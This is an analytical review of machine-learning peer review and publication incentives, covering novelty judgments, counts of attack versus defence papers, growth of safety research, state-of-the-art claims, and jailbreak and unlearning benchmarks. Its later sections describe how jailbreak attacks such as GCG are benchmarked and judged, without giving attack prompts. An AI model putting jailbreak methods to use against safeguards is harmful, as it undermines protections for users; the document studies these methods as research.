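Boudreau and colleagues randomised who read each proposal but couldn't randomise how novel it was, so this result does not rest on the randomisation. They controlled for the proposal's topic, its length and its author's publication record, and adding further controls hardly changed the estimate. They acknowledge that very novel proposals may still really be worse on average. They also had to estimate the effect from a subset of the scores, the 689 given to proposals from inside the university.

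The randomisation does establish that expertise affects scores. Evaluators whose research was closest to a proposal gave it about one point less than those whose research was furthest away, probably because specialists notice more faults. If this is also true in machine learning, popular topics may get harsher reviews, since it is easier to find close experts for them. That would count against the idea that reviewers are lenient with jailbreak papers, though nobody seems to have checked.

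### What reviewers complain about

ICLR makes its reviews public, even for many rejected papers, so researchers can study what reviewers write. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that revises papers in response to AI reviews. To find out what revision could fix, its developers had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, sort reviewers' criticisms of 500 randomly chosen rejected ICLR papers into problems of execution and problems with the idea. Execution covered missing baselines, weak evidence, unsupported claims and unclear writing, and the idea category covered lack of novelty or significance. Execution accounted for 48% of the rejections, the idea for 35%, and both for the remaining 17%.

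Weak ideas therefore played a part in about half of the rejections and poor execution in about two thirds. The tally puts missing baselines in the same category as bad writing, so it has no separate rate for missing baselines or for too few experiments. It also covers only rejected papers, and reviewers criticise accepted ones almost as much. *PRAIB* (2026) counted the separate criticisms in 804 human reviews from 2025 and found an average of 5.93 for rejected papers and 5.24 for accepted ones. Complaints about baselines may be too common to help much in predicting whether a paper will be accepted.

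Scores for particular criteria predict decisions better. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate each paper's technical and empirical novelty and significance. For each rating, *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) compares the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which the reviewers agreed. High novelty matched acceptance and low novelty matched rejection for 93.5% of papers on the technical rating and 97.0% on the empirical one. ICLR rejected essentially every paper that all its reviewers rated low in novelty.

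These figures exaggerate the link for a typical paper, because they leave out the middle of the range and every paper on which reviewers disagreed. The same people also gave both the novelty ratings and the overall scores, and a reviewer who dislikes a paper may mark it down on everything. The same work compared automatic measures of novelty with the reviewers' ratings. Some appeared to agree, but every correlation disappeared when the comparison covered only accepted papers. The measures had probably picked up general quality, which tends to go with novelty.

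*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) finds that reviewers' overall ratings correlate most strongly with their scores for contribution, and next with their scores for soundness. The overall ratings nearly determine whether a paper is accepted. According to *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), a rule that rejects every paper with an average rating below 6 would have matched 87.8% of ICLR's 2025 decisions on 8,655 papers. So authors who want their papers accepted have good reason to care about what reviewers count as a contribution, even more than about soundness. We can't tell from these correlations whether reviewers count a higher benchmark score as a contribution.

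There is some indirect evidence that reviewers reward clear improvements over earlier results. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) includes a set of instructions for AI reviewers that imitates human reviewers. The instructions ask whether results show a "significant and clear improvement" over state-of-the-art baselines, and they describe lack of novelty as one of the most common reasons for rejection. They summarize a set of reviews without giving counts, so they can't show how much a bigger improvement helps a paper.

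Complaints about novelty are hard to count. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) selected the 200 papers from ICLR 2025 whose reviews used the vocabulary of novelty most heavily. In 18 of them, the words mostly referred to parts of the paper, and the reviews contained little real assessment. In the others, reviewers tended to check the authors' claims against earlier work. That's encouraging, but the selection would have missed a reviewer who wrote only "limited novelty". *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) used an AI model to extract remarks about novelty from ICLR 2026 reviews, and a human annotator disputed some of the results. In two cases the annotator thought the remark was not about novelty, and in a third the annotator thought a remark was positive when the model had labeled it negative.

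Outside machine learning, *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) studied 15,328 *Nature Communications* papers and their reviews. Authors and reviewers both emphasized new results most, although reviewers also considered other kinds of novelty. Reviewers disagreed more about the novelty of papers that used promotional language, but only when the papers were moderately innovative. Researchers with such papers may have the most to gain from how they describe their work.

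### Reviewers who use AI

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that ICML ran in 2026 to compare two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy banned them entirely. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper. The experiment covered 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted either policy. The organisers moved a random tenth of these papers to the conservative policy and left the rest under the permissive one.

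The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers it had moved and 26.5% of the others, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned a policy to reviewers who were happy with either, and compared the two groups' scores on 940 papers that both had reviewed. The average difference was 0.002 points.

Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the conservative policy admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted a forbidden use. The AI-text detector Pangram classified 48% of a sample of reviews from the randomised conservative group as written by humans, compared with 35% from the permissive group. The policy therefore changed reviewers' behaviour, but by less than the organisers wanted. The trial measures the effect of the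 policy, which is probably smaller than the effect of AI use itself.

The trial also can't show whether AI changes how reviewers treat novelty or benchmark gains. It compared scores across all papers, so it would miss a shift in which unusual papers lost half a point and conventional ones gained as much. Detecting this would require a separate measure of each paper's novelty.

Liu and colleagues cite two studies that compared human and AI judgments more directly. Shin and colleagues (2025) found that off-the-shelf language models focused more on technical validity and less on novelty than human experts did. Machado (2026) studied 139 Austrian grant proposals and found that human evaluators were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as more novel, while GPT-4o was not. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might do better.

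AI reviewers do not always overlook novelty, though. The AI reviewer in *AppliedScientist* kept raising objections about novelty until the last round of revision, often citing earlier work, but dropped its objections about missing experiments and baselines once the system had supplied them. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, describes a different kind of error in the reviews of one ICLR 2025 paper. There, 30% of the human reviewers' statements about novelty were negative and 20% were unclear, while an AI reviewer called the paper novel or somewhat novel in every statement it made on the subject. The human and AI reviewers identified the same main contributions but differed in how they handled doubt. This is a single illustrative example, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs.

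If AI reviewers give less weight to novelty, replications might benefit, because a careful re-test of a published result offers little beyond technical validity. Exploratory work would lose one of its advantages. But the effect would depend on the model and on how reviewers use it, and *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* argues that AI judgments of novelty are unstable, so an author could hardly plan a research programme around them.

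### The written rules

The conferences' reviewing instructions are more tolerant than the complaints suggest. ICLR asks reviewers to consider a paper's significance and adds that this "does not necessarily require state-of-the-art results". It wants submissions to demonstrate new and relevant knowledge, whether theoretical, empirical or useful to practitioners. By that standard, a paper showing that a well-known defence fails would qualify even if it proposed nothing better.

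NeurIPS offers a "Concept & Feasibility" label for ideas too large to validate in a single paper. These papers can present less evidence, but NeurIPS warns that the bar for originality and significance is high. In its evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS tells reviewers to be specific and to support complaints such as lack of novelty. ACL Rolling Review has a similar rule against calling a paper "not novel" without a citation. Both instructions suggest that reviewers sometimes make this complaint carelessly.

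According to Kim and colleagues, ICML's 2026 main track invited original research, with an emphasis on novel methods, empirical findings and theoretical advances. CoRL, a robot learning conference, tells reviewers in its *instruction for reviews* to evaluate the "significance and novelty of the results". Novelty is thus an official criterion at both conferences, and reviewers who reject a paper for lacking it are following the rules. ICLR and NeurIPS don't officially require a new state of the art, so an ICLR reviewer who rejects a paper only because it doesn't beat the best score is ignoring the conference's rules.

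Reviewers need comparisons with baselines to know whether a method is useful. But a reviewer can ask for another baseline out of curiosity about the method or in the hope that the method loses, and the review will often read the same either way. An analysis of reviews could separate these motives by checking whether and how reviewers changed their scores after a paper added the requested baseline and its method lost.

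The rules also can't make reviewers check what they read. ICML's main track collected 90,822 reviews from 17,310 reviewers, who had four weeks to write about five each. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified a flaw inserted in a paper. That is consistent with a good deal of proxy review, although the flaw may have been hard to spot.

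### Where replication stands

Researchers' complaints about the emphasis on novelty are strongest when it comes to replication, and the evidence comes mostly from what they say. *From Papers to Progress* (Cusati and Brown, 2026) analysed a survey of 280 software engineering researchers, conducted before a session on the field's future at its 2026 main conference. More than half had at least ten years' experience, and 44% had published 11 or more papers in three years. Respondents complained that reviewers are reluctant to accept replications, which one called "thankless volunteer work", and that too much effort goes into chasing novelty.

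Cusati and Brown quote these comments but don't report what share of respondents agreed with them. Two researchers read the comments in what the paper calls a lightweight analysis. Respondents chose to answer, and people unhappy with the system may be more likely to do so. Cusati and Brown warn that the survey does not prove the specific failures they describe and that their proposals may not suit other fields. Their claim that replications face a higher bar for acceptance relies on earlier literature.

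Software engineering resembles machine learning in that researchers publish mainly at selective conferences, submissions have risen quickly, and much of the work consists of building a tool and comparing it with others. Machine learning researchers therefore probably face a bias against replication like the one software engineers resent. The survey is evidence that researchers in a similar field feel discouraged from replicating, but it doesn't show how strong that feeling is in machine learning or whether reviewers there reject replications more often. A survey of machine learning researchers could measure the strength of the feeling, and it seems feasible, since Kim and colleagues got 1,486 responses from ICML reviewers and chairs when they asked about AI.

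Cusati and Brown also cite an attempt to get 131 published software engineering tools working again, which succeeded with 76 of them after thousands of hours of work. This weakens the assumption that replication is neglected even though it takes little work. Re-running a jailbreak on the same open-weight model may be quick when the code is available and still works. Otherwise, the replicator may have to rebuild the method from the paper, which could easily take longer than inventing a small variation on it. The work involved may therefore explain some of the shortage of replications.

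### Why novelty can both help and hurt

ICLR accepts papers that reviewers rate as novel and rejects those they rate as lacking novelty. In the medical grant competition, the most novel proposals got the lowest scores. Both findings can be true if reviewers reward novelty only up to a point. Boudreau and colleagues' curve fits this, with scores rising at first and falling for the most novel fifth. On such a curve, a replication and a proposal that abandons the field's usual methods would both score lower than a modest departure from existing work.

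The two findings also rest on different measures of novelty. ICLR's novelty ratings are the reviewers' own opinions, and a reviewer who admires a paper is likely to call it novel, while one who finds it baffling may call it unclear or poorly motivated. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty from combinations of subject terms, independently of the evaluators' opinions. Reviewers can therefore value novelty and still fail to recognise it in the strangest work. Machado's result fits this explanation, because the human evaluators in that study favoured the proposals that people had rated as novel.

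A third difference is that ICLR judges finished papers, while the medical school judged proposals. A finished paper can show that a strange idea works, which may remove some of the evaluators' doubt. Reviewers may therefore penalise extreme novelty less in papers than in proposals. Testing an unfamiliar method on a benchmark that reviewers know could help, but only for ideas that existing benchmarks can measure.

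If the same curve holds for safety research, reviewers would favour a new jailbreak that differs somewhat from earlier ones and does better on a benchmark they know. They would be less favourable to a paper that re-tests an old jailbreak or argues that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. This prediction depends on a curve from one medical school. Researchers could test it by applying a novelty measure like Boudreau and colleagues' to ICLR submissions, whose scores are public, and checking whether scores fall for the most novel ones.

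## What gets published: counts of topics, attacks and defences

If reviewers' tastes steer researchers towards attacks, the published literature should contain many papers on them. Several researchers have counted, and their results depend a good deal on which papers they included.

### Attacks and defences in surveys of AI security

Zhang began with 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers, which are surveys that security researchers write to organise a fairly mature topic. Zhang labelled the works in their bibliographies by hand. A work was an attack paper if its main contribution was to find, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a weakness. It was a defence paper if it mainly prevented, detected or reduced such weaknesses, or proved that a system resists them. Zhang left out benchmarks, datasets, surveys and papers with no dominant side. After removing duplicates, Zhang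 had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, 1,162 in total, for an attack-to-defence ratio of 1.24.

Zhang writes that 11 of the 16 surveys cite more attacks than defences. The paper's appendix shows 12, though one of them is nearly a tie (28 attacks and 26 defences).

Across all 16 bibliographies, counting duplicates, the ratio of attack papers to defence papers is 787 to 563, or 1.40. Two surveys have a large effect on this ratio. One covers black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send a model inputs and look at its outputs. It cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, and leaving it out lowers the ratio to 1.10. The other covers certified robustness, meaning mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input won't change a model's answer. It cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, and leaving it out raises the ratio to 1.92.

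Zhang noticed that the surveys with the most attacks each cover a particular kind of attack, while those with the most defences mostly cover a particular defence or type of guarantee. The ratio of attacks to defences therefore partly reflects which topics people chose to survey.

Zhang also counted attacks and defences in other surveys, on subjects such as deepfakes, speech recognition and unlearning, and calculated the ratio of attacks to defences for 15 of them. The mean was 2.15, but averaging ratios tends to exaggerate the lead of attacks. A survey with four attacks per defence and another with four defences per attack would average 2.1, although their imbalances are equal and opposite. The 15 also omit a survey of unlearning for which Zhang's appendix lists 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. With that survey included, the 16 have 641 attack papers and 442 defence papers, so attacks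 still lead, but by a smaller ratio of 1.45 to 1.

Three of these surveys are about jailbreaks. One has 53 attack papers and 30 defence papers, another has 25 and 31, and the third has 41 and 8. The ratio of attack to defence papers ranges from 0.8 to 5.1 even though the topic is the same, so one survey's ratio is not a reliable figure for jailbreak research as a whole.

Zhang's evidence on timing is weaker than it looks because it relies on the difference between the numbers of attack and defence papers. If both grow at the same rate, that difference grows too, even though their ratio stays the same. In the 16 bibliographies, attack papers pulled ahead around 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. Zhang uses this to answer people who think a young field should concentrate on attacks until it understands the threats, since on that view the gap ought to close as the field matures. The gap narrowed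 after 2022, which Zhang reasonably attributes to surveys not having caught up with recent work.

### Security conferences and machine learning conferences

The most useful part of Zhang's data for the complaint about machine learning conferences is the split by venue.

| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| All security venues (189 attacks, 90 defences) | 2.10 |
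| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| All AI venues (332 attacks, 297 defences) | 1.12 |
| ECCV (computer vision) | 17.00 |
| ICCV (computer vision) | 10.00 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| AAAI (general AI) | 0.71 |

In this sample, the security and computer vision conferences published more attacks than defences. Some of the vision ratios may rest on very few papers, since ECCV's could come from 17 attacks and one defence. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all published more defences than attacks, although ICLR's numbers are nearly equal. This is some evidence against the claim that their reviewers prefer attacks.

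The large number of published defences is compatible with the claim that reviewers at the main machine learning conferences accept defences without a hard test, since that would also produce many of them. So if there is an imbalance at these conferences, it is probably in how many of the defences last, and researchers would have to re-test them to find out.

*Landseer* (2026), a study of machine learning defences, gives some independent support for the venue pattern. Of the 54 works it collected, 28 appeared at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and 7 at the four big security conferences. The 54 works are a selection, so they don't show what share of all defences appears at each venue, but they fit the idea that people who build defences for machine learning models publish mainly at machine learning conferences.

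Authors' choices of where to submit could produce that pattern even if reviewers had no preference. Someone with a striking attack may send it to a security conference, where the audience cares about real systems, and someone with a new training method that resists attacks may send it to ICML. The survey on certified robustness probably contributes too. Such work is mathematical and suits NeurIPS and ICML, so the survey's 162 defence papers may account for much of the lead that defences have there. Zhang doesn't give the venue ratios without that survey.

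Most of the 16 surveys are also about older subjects, such as image classifiers, training data leaks and model theft, and only two are specifically about language models. The ratio of 0.82 at NeurIPS is therefore weak evidence about how its reviewers treat jailbreak papers.

### What the rejected papers could tell us

Counts of published papers reflect both what authors submit and what reviewers accept. Separating the two requires data on rejected papers, which ICLR makes public. González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, collected the abstracts, keywords, scores and decisions for 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024. They mapped the abstracts in two dimensions, with similar abstracts close together, and looked at where the accepted papers fell. They saw no systematic differences between subfields, which they took to suggest that ICLR's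 decisions weren't biased towards particular topics.

If reviewers accepted, say, reinforcement learning papers at twice the usual rate, a map like this would show it. It is a poor way to compare attacks with defences, because papers on both use much the same vocabulary and end up next to each other. González-Márquez and Kobak don't separate them in their labels either, and put 870 submissions into a single class called "adversarial".

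The keywords behind that class show how much depends on the labels. Authors used "adversarial attack" or "adversarial attacks" 227 times and "adversarial defense" only 50 times, which looks like more than four attacks for each defence. But they also used "adversarial training" 217 times and "adversarial robustness" 241 times. Adversarial training is the best-known defence, and much of the work on robustness is about improving it. If all of these keywords count as defence, the total is 508 and defences lead by more than two to one. (One paper can have several keywords, so these are not counts of papers.)

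Other studies of ICLR's record have the same problem. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) compares acceptance by topic, but its adversarial category includes any paper that mentions attacks, backdoors, adversarial training or certified robustness. ICLR's own subject areas are even broader. According to *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of AI-written text in reviews, 535 papers at ICLR 2024 had "Societal Considerations including Fairness, Safety, Privacy" as their primary area.

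The one result that isolates attacks supports the complaint. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) sorted ICLR 2020 submissions into fine-grained topics. Black-box adversarial attacks had the highest acceptance rate, 53.33%, against 26.5% for the whole conference. But that rate could come from as few as 8 acceptances out of 15 submissions, in which case the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 75%. The top topic in a long list of small ones also probably owes its rank partly to luck. Because the data cover a single year, before chatbots, the result is little more than a reason to look further.

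Someone could apply Zhang's definitions to the abstracts of ICLR submissions and compare acceptance rates for attacks and defences. If ICLR accepted 30% of attack papers and 25% of defence papers, a researcher would need about 1,250 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ICLR might now have enough, since its record for 2017 to 2025 holds 36,113 papers (Huang, 2026, *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*). To show bias, the researcher would also have to compare attacks and defences that reviewers had rated equally sound.

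Huang used the same record to test whether reviewers recognise papers that later change the direction of research. The method learns two positions for each paper from the citation network, one based on the work it builds on and the other on the work that builds on it. The further apart the two positions are, the more the paper seems to have redirected the research around it. This distance had almost no correlation with reviewers' scores (at most 0.005 in either direction), and its average was nearly the same for accepted and rejected papers.

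Huang's result doesn't settle whether reviewers mark down very unusual work. If scores rose with novelty and then fell for the most novel papers, as they did in Boudreau and colleagues' medical grant competition, the overall correlation could still be close to zero. The measure also covers only 62% of submissions. Huang couldn't match 23% of submissions to a citation record, and most of those were rejected papers that their authors never posted publicly.

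### How the topics of safety research changed

Zhang's counts cover security, which overlaps with AI safety but leaves out much of it. The largest count of safety papers is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which argues that safety research ignores harm to Black people. To test this, Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. The ten are NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, three conferences on language processing, and three on AI ethics.

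A language model first sorted each paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, and put doubtful cases in safety or ethics. A second model then rated how central safety or ethics was to each of the 8,374 papers in those two classes and assigned each paper a subfield. Excluding papers that mentioned safety only in passing left 2,182 safety papers.

Silva and Oduro checked the labels by running samples through a model from another family. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper and 85% of the time on its group of subfields. The labels matched less closely on how central safety was to a paper, so the total number of safety papers is less certain than the split between subfields. One of the researchers read the abstracts where the labels differed and chose the original label in 96 of 131 cases.

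By this count, the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all papers accepted at the ten conferences rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. The mix of subfields also changed. The paper counts below are calculated from Silva and Oduro's percentages.

| Group of subfields | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
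| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% (6 papers) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations and alignment theory | 17.6% (6 papers) | 0.6% (about 8) |

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of how an ideal decision-maker would reason. Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared". Its share of safety papers did, but the number of papers barely changed while the rest of the field grew 38-fold. The 2020 share is also imprecise, because there were only 34 safety papers that year and two more or fewer on agent foundations would have moved it by six percentage points.

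The rise from 18% to 60% also needs explaining, because "defence" in the group's name is misleading. Its "Robustness, Defense & Systemic Control" part has 549 papers over the six years, of which 422 are about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 127 are about adversarial robustness. The 124 papers on safeguards, meaning protections around a model, are in the threat-modelling part. Another 398 papers are about alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend.

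The attack-to-defence ratio in Silva and Oduro's figures depends on what counts as defence. Red-teaming outnumbers safeguards by 3.4 to 1. The ratio falls to 1.7 if adversarial robustness also counts as defence, and to 0.65 if alignment training does too. The 1.7 ratio seems the fairest to me, since alignment training has many aims besides resisting attacks. It is still only a rough guide, because some red-teaming papers also propose defences and some robustness papers are attacks. By that ratio, the newer work on language models leans towards attacks, even at conferences where Zhang's older literature leans slightly towards defences.

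Publication incentives are only one possible explanation for the shift. In 2020 no widely used chatbot was trained to refuse requests, so there was nothing to jailbreak. Work on red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards all grew once such chatbots existed. Agent foundations fits the incentive explanation better, because it has no benchmark, seldom produces a table of results, and didn't grow when the other topics did. But people who work on it often write for online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and Silva and Oduro counted only papers in the main programmes of conferences, so the number of people doing this work could have grown a lot without affecting the count.

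Silva and Oduro's data on methods bear more directly on the role of benchmarks. They found that 94% of safety papers at these conferences rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers study people, and 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems. This pattern could arise because reviewers want numbers, but also because safety researchers study models, which they can run easily.

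Some topics that researchers call urgent hardly appear. Over the six years, only 28 papers were about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Part of the reason may be that testing the most capable models is expensive and some tests need dangerous material. Companies and government institutes also publish much of this work in their own reports, which are not counted here.

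### How fast the field grew depends on its definition

Silva and Oduro use a narrow definition of safety, close to the one in AI companies' own safety policies. They count work on making language models more robust as safety, but class the same work on image classifiers as reliability. They compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller (2026), who use a broader definition. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller label as safety, Silva and Oduro label only 27% as safety.

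Broader definitions give a much larger field that grew more slowly. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, counts 11,829 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. That is 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. American output grew by 66% over the period and Chinese output by 365%, both far less than 38-fold.

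Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, read fewer papers more carefully. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found. Publications had grown steadily since 2016. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that resists correction. Their sample therefore resembles traditional engineering more than jailbreak research. It also ends before most of the growth that Silva and Oduro found.

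The claim that jailbreaks or unlearning have taken over safety research is much more plausible for language model safety at the big conferences than for the tens of thousands of articles in the broader count.

### Claims to the state of the art

Another complaint about incentives is that reviewers want a new best score. In *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six conferences for "state of the art" and its variants.

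| Conference | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | 22.3% | 23.4% |
| ICLR | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| NeurIPS | 25.0% | 27.7% |
| AAAI | 36.8% | 36.4% |
| CVPR | 53.3% | 41.2% |
| ACL (language processing) | 32.7% | 19.7% |

About three quarters of the papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences do not use the phrase in their abstracts, so acceptance does not require it. Oh points out that a search like this misses papers that claim the best performance in other words. It also counts abstracts that use the phrase for somebody else's method, so the share of papers that claim the best performance could be higher or lower. Oh looked only at accepted papers. Running the same search on ICLR's rejected abstracts would take very little work and would show whether papers that use the phrase are accepted more often.

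Oh's main contribution is an audit of how well rankings support such claims. Most benchmarks consist of several tasks or datasets, and the method with the best average comes first. Oh applies three tests to the winner of each comparison between two models:

- **Size.** The average lead, divided by the standard deviation of the lead across tasks, should be more than 0.2.
- **Consistency.** The winner should do better on more than 60% of the tasks.
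- **Stability.** Reversing the ranking should require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if the winner fails any of these tests. Suppose method A beats method B by 10 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of four others. A's average is 1.2 points higher, so A ranks first. The standard deviation of the lead is 4.9, so the effect size is 0.24, which narrowly passes. But A wins on only 20% of the tasks, and removing the task it won reverses the ranking. A paper could truthfully report that A has the best average, though most readers would take "state of the art" to mean more than that.

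Oh ran the tests on ten public leaderboards, covering language models, speech recognition, video generation, forecasting and other areas, and compared up to 20 of the top models on each. Across all ten, a little over half of the comparisons were fragile, ranging from 39% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to 75% on one forecasting leaderboard. On MMLU the problem was worst among the top ten models, where claims to the state of the art are made. The failure rates were about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

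The label "fragile" is broad because it applies to any winner that fails even one of the three tests. On seven of the ten leaderboards, fewer than 30% of comparisons failed the test of size. A benchmark's tasks may also be varied on purpose, and the model with the best average can be the right choice for someone who needs it for all of them. Oh accepts this and objects only to the stronger wording. The audit compares models on leaderboards, so it doesn't measure how often papers make claims that their own tables don't support.

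None of the ten leaderboards is about safety, and Oh's tests don't transfer easily to a typical jailbreak paper. If a paper compares two attacks on four models, removing one model removes 25% of the evidence, so the winner passes the stability test automatically. The test can't detect an unstable result when there are fewer than five models or datasets. A small comparison can be just as unreliable as a large one, and repeating it with different models, different requests and a different judge would show whether its result holds.

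Benchmarks can also keep shaping research after they stop being informative. Oh cites a finding by Ott and colleagues (2022) that many benchmarks saturate quickly, with the top methods scoring close together near the limit, and that researchers still use them to rank methods. A paper on such a benchmark can claim a new best score with a gain too small to matter. A shared benchmark for jailbreaks or unlearning makes methods easy to compare, but if it saturates or measures the wrong thing, many of the papers that use it have the same fault.

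## How jailbreak and unlearning research grew around shared benchmarks

Chatbot users were writing jailbreaks before academics had a standard way to measure them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Shen, Backes and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,405 jailbreak prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023. To compare methods, researchers had to agree on which requests to make, which models to attack, and how to judge whether an attack had worked.

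### Jailbreak benchmarks

In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published AdvBench, a list of about 500 harmful requests, together with an automated attack called GCG. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals. This check runs instantly, but it can count nonsense as success. AdvBench did not prescribe target models, and researchers mostly picked small open-weight ones they could run themselves.

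Two fuller benchmarks followed in 2024. A group led by Mantas Mazeika released HarmBench in February, and a group led by Patrick Chao released JailbreakBench in March.

| | AdvBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | About 500 harmful | 510 harmful | 100 harmful, 100 harmless |
| Judge | List of refusal phrases | Classifier trained for the purpose | Language model, chosen after a comparison of judges |
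| Target models at launch | No fixed set | 32 | 4 |

The model counts come from *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies of prompt-based attacks on language models and defences against them. According to the same review, HarmBench tested 18 attacks and one defence at its launch, while JailbreakBench tested four attacks and five defences. HarmBench was therefore mainly a ranking of attacks. JailbreakBench's harmless requests expose defences that work by refusing everything, so they serve the same purpose as a retain set in unlearning. JailbreakBench also keeps a public archive of the prompts that attacks produced, so researchers can re-test a published attack without rebuilding it.

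Researchers kept using AdvBench after newer benchmarks appeared. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) still uses 50 AdvBench requests, which an earlier group had selected to remove duplicates and near-duplicates. Reusing an old list makes new results easier to compare with earlier ones, which probably matters to authors whose reviewers will ask about baselines. It also means that three years of papers have tested methods on much the same few dozen requests.

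*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems, measures how much worse a system behaves under attack. Testers record how often it misbehaves on ordinary safety prompts, then alter the same prompts with known jailbreak techniques and compare the results with that baseline. If system A gives unsafe answers to 2% of the ordinary prompts and 20% of the altered ones, and system B to 30% and 38%, system B's rate rises less under attack, but it is worse in both conditions. The benchmark's documentation includes a warning about this case and a recommendation to treat baseline safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties.

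This design scores systems, so nobody can top it by inventing a slightly stronger attack, which removes one reason to write papers on such attacks. But the test is static because it relies on known techniques, and a developer could do well on it by patching only those techniques.

### Unlearning benchmarks

Researchers were removing single examples from simple models more than twenty years ago. Interest grew after the European Union passed its data protection law, the GDPR, in 2016. The law gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data, and machine learning researchers often took this to cover models trained on the data, although lawyers still dispute that. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting problem. Throwing away a model trained on thousands of people's data because one person asked would be extreme.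 Retraining without that person's data removes it exactly, but this is often prohibitively expensive for a large model and may have to be repeated after the next request. Unlearning methods are meant to achieve a similar result at lower cost.

Privacy was already an established topic at machine learning conferences. Silva and Oduro found that almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, while papers at the two specialist AI ethics conferences are spread across governance, participation and accountability. NeurIPS also hosted an unlearning competition in 2023, before the main unlearning benchmarks for language models existed.

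Those benchmarks came quickly. The table relies mostly on Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*.

| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Test of forgetting | Test of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter (2023) | The *Harry Potter* books | GPT-4 marks answers to 300 questions from 0 to 5 | Standard tests of general ability |
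| TOFU (January 2024) | Facts about some of 200 invented authors | Comparison with a model that never saw those authors | Questions about other authors and general facts |
| WMDP (March 2024) | Expert knowledge useful for bioweapons or cyberattacks | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Accuracy on related college subjects |
| RWKU (2024) | Facts about 200 celebrities | Questions, plus attempts to recover the facts indirectly | Five general abilities, including reasoning and truthfulness |

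TOFU first trains a small model on 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each invented author. The unlearning method must then make the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). Since the authors don't exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else. The training is short, so a researcher can easily repeat it without the forgotten authors to get an exact standard for comparison.

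WMDP has no such standard, because nobody can list every document a model learned virology from. It measures accuracy on four-option questions, so guessing gets 25%. A successful unlearning method should bring the model's accuracy on the dangerous questions close to that level while leaving its knowledge of ordinary biology and computer science intact.

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of particular training data from suppressing content in a model's answers. Deleting every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man from the training data would be removal, but the model might still draw something close to him. TOFU mainly tests removal, while WMDP tests whether a capability is gone, which is closer to suppression. A method could therefore do well on one and badly on the other. Papers that report both results as "unlearning" can make the field look more unified than it is.

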